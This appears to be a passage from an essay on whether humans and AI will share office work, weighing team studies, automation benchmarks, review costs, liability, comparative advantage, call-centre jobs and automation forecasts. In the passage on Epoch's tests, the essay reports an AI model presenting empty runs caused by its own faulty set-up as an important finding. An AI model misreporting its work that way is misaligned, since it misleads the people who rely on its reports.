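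On average across the experiments, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23). Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54).

| Task | Person alone (% correct) | AI alone (% correct) | Together (% correct) |
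|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81 | 73 | 90 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at judging when to overrule it. The person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems the researchers studied.

The same person can go from helping to harming without getting any worse. Suppose Helen checks an AI's sorting of 100 expense claims. She corrects 60 per cent of its errors, but also wrongly changes 5 per cent of the claims it got right:

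change in correct answers = errors corrected − correct answers spoiled

If the AI gets 10 of 100 claims wrong, she corrects 6 of them and spoils 4.5 correct ones, a net gain of 1.5. With a better model that gets only 2 wrong, she corrects 1.2 and spoils 4.9, a net loss of 3.7. Once the error rate falls below about 8 per cent, her employer would get more accurate results by leaving the AI's answers alone.

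The 2024 analysis is now mainly of historical interest, because it covers little generative AI. About 85 per cent of its results come from tasks that involved choosing from a fixed list of options. When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, though the results were too few to rule out chance. Writing a report is more like these creative tasks, so it was reasonable to hope that people and generative AI would work better together.

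*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments, all with generative AI. By late October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (effect size 0.53), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35). The margins of error are too wide to say that this loss has grown since 2024. Only 171 of the results include a test of the AI alone, and the researchers checked the agents' work on 30 papers at each stage. Still, the older and newer sets of studies barely overlap, and both show the same pattern.

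The best reply is that these experiments leave out much of what makes people useful at work. In most of the earlier ones, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and the person then chose an answer. Offices can divide the work between them, and Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in the newer experiments that did so. Those experiments may have differed in other ways, however. Their method also excludes tasks that neither side can do alone. If Helen knows from a phone call that a customer is about to go bankrupt, an AI without that information isn't a realistic substitute for her.

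Helen has that advantage because she has access to information the AI doesn't, and her employer can change that. Anthropic already expects its staff to hold discussions where agents can read them. If her employer records the phone call and lets the AI search the transcript, Helen has to contribute more than the news from the call.

### What happened in chess

Chess went through a period when people and computers were strongest together. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The following year Kasparov played in the first "advanced chess" match, in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mix of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. For years, people cited their win as evidence that a person with a computer would beat a computer alone.

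Chess programs kept improving, and a grandmaster who overrules one in a game of normal length will now usually choose a worse move. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use programs, people still decide which lines to explore. But most games between top players end in draws, so extra human effort rarely changes the result.

Office work differs from chess in ways that should make the partnership last longer. A chess program has complete information and fixed rules, and it can learn from millions of games against itself. An AI assistant can't practice dealing with a difficult client that way. But the amateurs' victory in 2005 did not show that the partnership in chess would last, and a present-day trial in which people with AI come out ahead does not show that it will last in office work.

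Professional chess players still exist because audiences want to watch people play, but tournaments forbid players to consult a computer during a game. If some white-collar work survives because clients want a person, it may also be done without an AI assistant, which would contradict the forecast.

### How much AI can already do alone

The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent can complete a real freelance project as well as the professional whom a client paid to do it. Human evaluators compare the two results on projects that include architecture, animation, data analysis and web applications. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. By the summer of 2026 the best score had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase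 in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, a result that Anthropic published with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The rise came partly from better models and partly from changes in how the agents were run. For the summer results, the Center for AI Safety let agents work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. An employer could do the same, so the gain has practical value, but it overstates how much the models themselves improved.

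A client who gives projects to an agent that succeeds two times in five still has to find out which two. Suppose a professional charges $600, an agent costs $150, and checking the agent's work takes $50 of somebody's time. If the work isn't good enough, the client hires the professional after all:

expected cost = 150 + 50 + (1 − success rate) × 600

At a success rate of 15.8 per cent this comes to $705, so going straight to the professional is cheaper. At 41.3 per cent it comes to $552, and trying the agent first is cheaper. The break-even point is 33 per cent. A person still checks the work in this example, but the professional loses two-fifths of the projects. Small improvements in AI may therefore have little effect on employment until the success rate passes the break-even point, and then a large one.

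In the summer tests, people were still better than AI at checking work. The Center's automated judge put the success rates of two new models at 18 and 19 per cent, while human evaluators put them at 6 and 8. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the three-dimensional model it was supposed to show was malformed. Noticing this required opening the three-dimensional model in the right program.

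The agents' success rates did not fall on projects that take people longer, so long projects gave professionals no special protection. Professionals may be better protected when their work, unlike a freelance brief, does not come with most of what they need to do it. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the tasks are so self-contained that even a high score would not mean AI can do a whole profession.

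Epoch AI's tests on its own work are closer to a job, because the models have to gather background, use several tools and meet the standard the research group sets for its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. That is still a failure, since Epoch would reject or revise work of that standard from an employee. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the empty runs as an important finding about those models.

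*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the staff standard on any task. Fable 5.2 came closest, averaging about 82 per cent.

AI failed every task partly because of how Epoch chooses them. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. If Epoch drops each task that AI masters, AI will fail all the tasks that remain, however many it has learned to do. The chart task is a small piece of evidence that the arrangement won't last.

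### Whether the improvement pays for the person's time

Even if Helen makes every report better, her employer may not want to pay for it. Suppose that a review takes $80 of her time and catches 60 per cent of errors, that each error costs the company $2,000, and that she never spoils a correct report:

value of a review = error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error

If one report in ten contains an error, the review is worth 0.10 × 0.60 × $2,000 = $120, and the company gains $40. If a better model makes an error in one report in fifty, the same review is worth $24 and the company loses $56.

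| Reports with an error (%) | Value of a review if an error costs $2,000 | Error cost above which a review pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $120 | $1,333 |
| 5 | $60 | $2,667 |
| 2 | $24 | $6,667 |
| 0.5 | $6 | $26,667 |

At a 2 per cent error rate, a review pays for itself only if an error costs more than about $6,700. By that measure, reviewing routine internal reports would not be worthwhile, but reviewing a company's annual accounts almost certainly would. As AI improves, people would end up checking only the most consequential work.

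Helen can also pick which reports to check. If 20 of 1,000 reports contain an error, and half of those are among the 100 riskiest, then one in ten of the risky reports is wrong and checking them is worth $120 each. Only about one in 90 of the other 900 is wrong, so checking those is worth about $13 each. The company should keep reviewing, but it needs only a tenth as many reviews as if it checked everything, so it no longer needs most of its reviewers.

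A defender of the partnership could fairly object that people do more than catch errors. If Helen's knowledge of the business makes a report $100 more useful, her $80 is well spent even when the AI makes no errors. Better AI may also lead companies to hand it larger decisions, where mistakes cost more. Both points support keeping people who have knowledge or judgement the AI lacks, but they do little to justify keeping an employee who only reads and approves the AI's output.

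### Law, clients and liability

Some rules keep people involved in the work regardless of the economics. American law requires listed companies to have an independent accountant audit their annual accounts. With some exceptions, European data-protection law gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Courts have also fined lawyers for filing documents that cited cases an AI had made up, which gives lawyers a strong reason to read what they sign.

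A rule that requires a person may not require much of that person's time, though. If an accountant who used to prepare and sign 20 sets of accounts a year now signs 200 prepared by AI, the profession can obey the law with a tenth of the staff. Regulators could demand evidence of a proper review, such as a minimum number of hours. But legislators could also loosen the rules, and clients would have good reason to ask for that if AI came to make fewer mistakes than accountants.

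Companies could also shift liability to the AI's supplier. They want somebody to be accountable because an AI can't lose its licence or pay damages, and a supplier can pay damages. If 2 per cent of reports contain an error and each error costs $2,000, the average loss is $40 a report. A supplier that charged $50 a report to cover every loss would make a profit on average, and the customer would pay less than the $80 for Helen's review, which misses four errors in ten. Money can't undo every kind of harm, so this works better for a late invoice than for a wrong diagnosis or a criminal charge.

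Clients may prefer people. Some companies have replaced call-centre staff with AI and soon hired people again, partly because customers wanted to speak to a person. This preference could last even if AI became better at the work, as it has in chess. But it probably depends on price. A bereaved customer might pay more to discuss an estate with a human lawyer, while few people would pay an extra $5 to ask a human about a late parcel.

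### New tasks and comparative advantage

Danish workers already report new tasks created by AI, such as checking its output. For these tasks to sustain employment, people would have to keep an advantage in them, but AI can learn new tasks too. One AI agent can check another's report, though it may share the other's blind spots. Earlier technologies also created jobs, but that precedent is less reassuring than usual because those technologies couldn't do the new work themselves.

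Economists reply with the theory of comparative advantage, which applies even if AI is better at everything. Under this theory, the best division of work depends on how much of one task each worker gives up to do another. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 20 reports or settle 10 supplier disputes, while Helen can write one report or settle two disputes. The AI gives up two reports for each dispute it settles, whereas Helen gives up only half a report. If she spends an hour on disputes, she saves the AI 12 minutes, in which it can write four more reports. She could have written only one in that hour, so total output is highest if she settles disputes.

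This argument shows that Helen can still be useful. It doesn't show that anyone will pay her well. An employer can always have the AI settle the disputes, so her hour is worth no more than the AI time it saves:

highest hourly pay = AI time saved × price of AI time = 0.2 hours × $50 = $10

If the price of AI time falls to $5 an hour, the limit falls to $1, and Helen would be better off not working. If AI time is scarce and valuable enough to cost $500 an hour, the limit is $100. Comparative advantage therefore protects pay only while AI remains expensive compared with what it can do. AI is expensive enough today for this protection to matter. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) says that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. But companies can use cheaper models for those tasks, and Fable 5.2 costs less than its predecessor.

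The theory also doesn't predict whether people will work alongside AI. In the example, Helen spends her day on disputes while the AI writes reports elsewhere. She has a job because the AI's time is better spent on other things, and she may never use an AI assistant. Someone could therefore fully accept comparative advantage and still expect the forecast to be wrong.

### The bottleneck argument

A more hopeful argument is that AI could make each hour of the work people still do more valuable. Many products need several steps, all of which have to happen, so if AI speeds up most of them, the remaining human steps limit total output. Something similar already happens at Anthropic, where human attention limits what agents produce.

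Suppose an advisory project takes Helen 36 hours of analysis and four hours of talking to the client, and the client pays $4,000, so she brings in $100 an hour. If AI takes over the analysis at almost no cost, she can serve ten clients in the same 40 hours. Even if competition cuts the fee to $1,000, she now brings in $250 an hour, which gives her employer good reason to keep her and gives her grounds to ask for a raise.

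The gain depends on the fee. At $300 a project she would bring in only $75 an hour, less than before. The fee is likely to fall a long way if many other people can talk to clients just as well, since they can now compete without being able to do the analysis. Unless clients want ten times as many projects, the industry also needs fewer advisers, even if those who stay earn more.

The work in Helen's four remaining hours is valuable only because AI can't do it. Once it can, her time is worth no more than the AI's. Her pay could rise for years while AI takes over one task after another, then drop when it takes the last. High pay in a partly automated job is therefore poor evidence that the job is safe. The bottleneck argument supports "always" only if some necessary tasks stay out of AI's reach for good, or if clients insist that a person do them.

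### Customer support as a test

Customer support is a good example of how these forces work in practice, because agents have had generative AI assistants since 2020 and companies have strong reasons to automate calls. *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026) contrasts continued growth in the Philippines with a forecast by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that customer support would be "totally gone".

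The call-centre industry has begun to shrink worldwide. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from October 2026, put the number of call-centre workers at 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The number had fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, but in none of the 62 before that. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to grow in step with other office work, but since the release of ChatGPT it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing. A general slump is therefore an unlikely explanation.

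In the Philippines, by contrast, contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Several things could explain the difference. The Philippine total includes work such as financial analysis and healthcare administration, so it could grow even if fewer people answered phones. It also covers 2025, while the global decline was steepest in the most recent quarter. Jobs may also be moving from richer countries. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that AI may make it easier to trade labour across borders by making language easier to trade.

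The Philippine industry once aimed for 2.5 million workers by 2028 across all its information-technology and business services, but its best case is now 2.14 million. The Straits Times points out that this looks partly like a correction of an overambitious target, since reaching the new figure would take growth of about 4 per cent a year, close to the 3.7 per cent achieved in 2025. American proposals to discourage companies from sending calls abroad could also slow hiring, independently of automation.

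The global decline does not by itself mean that AI is answering customers without human agents. In the study by Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, agents with an assistant needed 13 per cent less time per issue. If every agent saved that much time and the number of issues stayed the same, companies would need 13 per cent fewer agents.

Assistance alone could therefore account for a fall more than twice as large as the actual one. Chatbots that deal with customers without an agent probably contribute too, but we can't separate the two effects without knowing what share of customers' problems those chatbots resolve. So far, customer support is evidence against both the prediction of "totally gone" within a few years and the idea that an occupation is safe because its workers have good assistants.

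The people who leave rarely move up. Only 10.8 per cent of those who change occupation go into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half go to other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay. New and better tasks may be appearing elsewhere in the economy, but other people are getting most of them.

### Forecasts of when AI could do the work alone

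Forecasters who have thought hard about full automation disagree widely about when to expect it. The table lists forecasts recent enough to account for current AI, or at least its direct predecessors.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI researcher | November 2026 | More than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 |
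| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, AI researcher | November 2026 | About a 20% chance of the outcome that Kokotajlo expects; full automation by 2040 as a median |
| US Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2025 | Total American employment 3.1% higher in 2034 than in 2024, with fewer customer-service jobs |

*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) argues that AI should match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI has made astonishing progress, because researchers can test whether each idea works. Once AI can do AI research itself, he argues, progress would accelerate rapidly in an intelligence explosion.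 Many years of progress would happen in one, and the resulting systems would master every other field.

The weakest step in Patel's argument is from problems with checkable answers to everything else. He accepts that progress in mathematics has been fastest where results are easy to verify. Much office work and some AI research are harder to check, as GPT-6 Astra showed when it mistook its own faulty set-up for a discovery. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, recorded later that month, Patel said that people are wrong to think a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, and that the models are held back by their inability to learn as people do. His forecast depends on automated research fixing that limitation.

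Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed their forecasts in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November. Erdil's forecast is much more cautious, but it still counts against "always". His median for full automation is 2040, which means he thinks it is as likely to come before that year as after it. An accountant who starts work at 22 in 2026 would be 36 in 2040. Full automation presumably includes physical work, so AI may well be able to do most office work sooner.

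The Bureau projects that Americans will hold 5.2 million more jobs in 2034 (Contact Center Pipeline, 2025). This projection and Erdil's forecast could both be right, because the projection ends six years before Erdil's median date. The projection also covers total employment, much of it in healthcare, so white-collar work could fall sharply even if the projection is correct.

None of these forecasters predicts that people and AI will share white-collar work indefinitely. They differ mainly on how long Licklider's interim will last. Employers also might not use AI for everything it is forecast to be able to do, because a capable system could still be too expensive, or the law or clients could require a person. Those obstacles could extend the interim by years in auditing or medicine, but only briefly in data entry.

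A few years' difference in timing can determine whether an employer trains anyone. In the earlier example, an employer needed three and a half years from the start of training to recover what it spent on a trainee accountant, or seven and a half if AI could do her early work cheaply. If she starts at the end of 2026, the employer breaks even in the middle of 2030 or the middle of 2034. It might lose money in either case on Patel's timetable, but it would probably make money in both on Erdil's if she stays.
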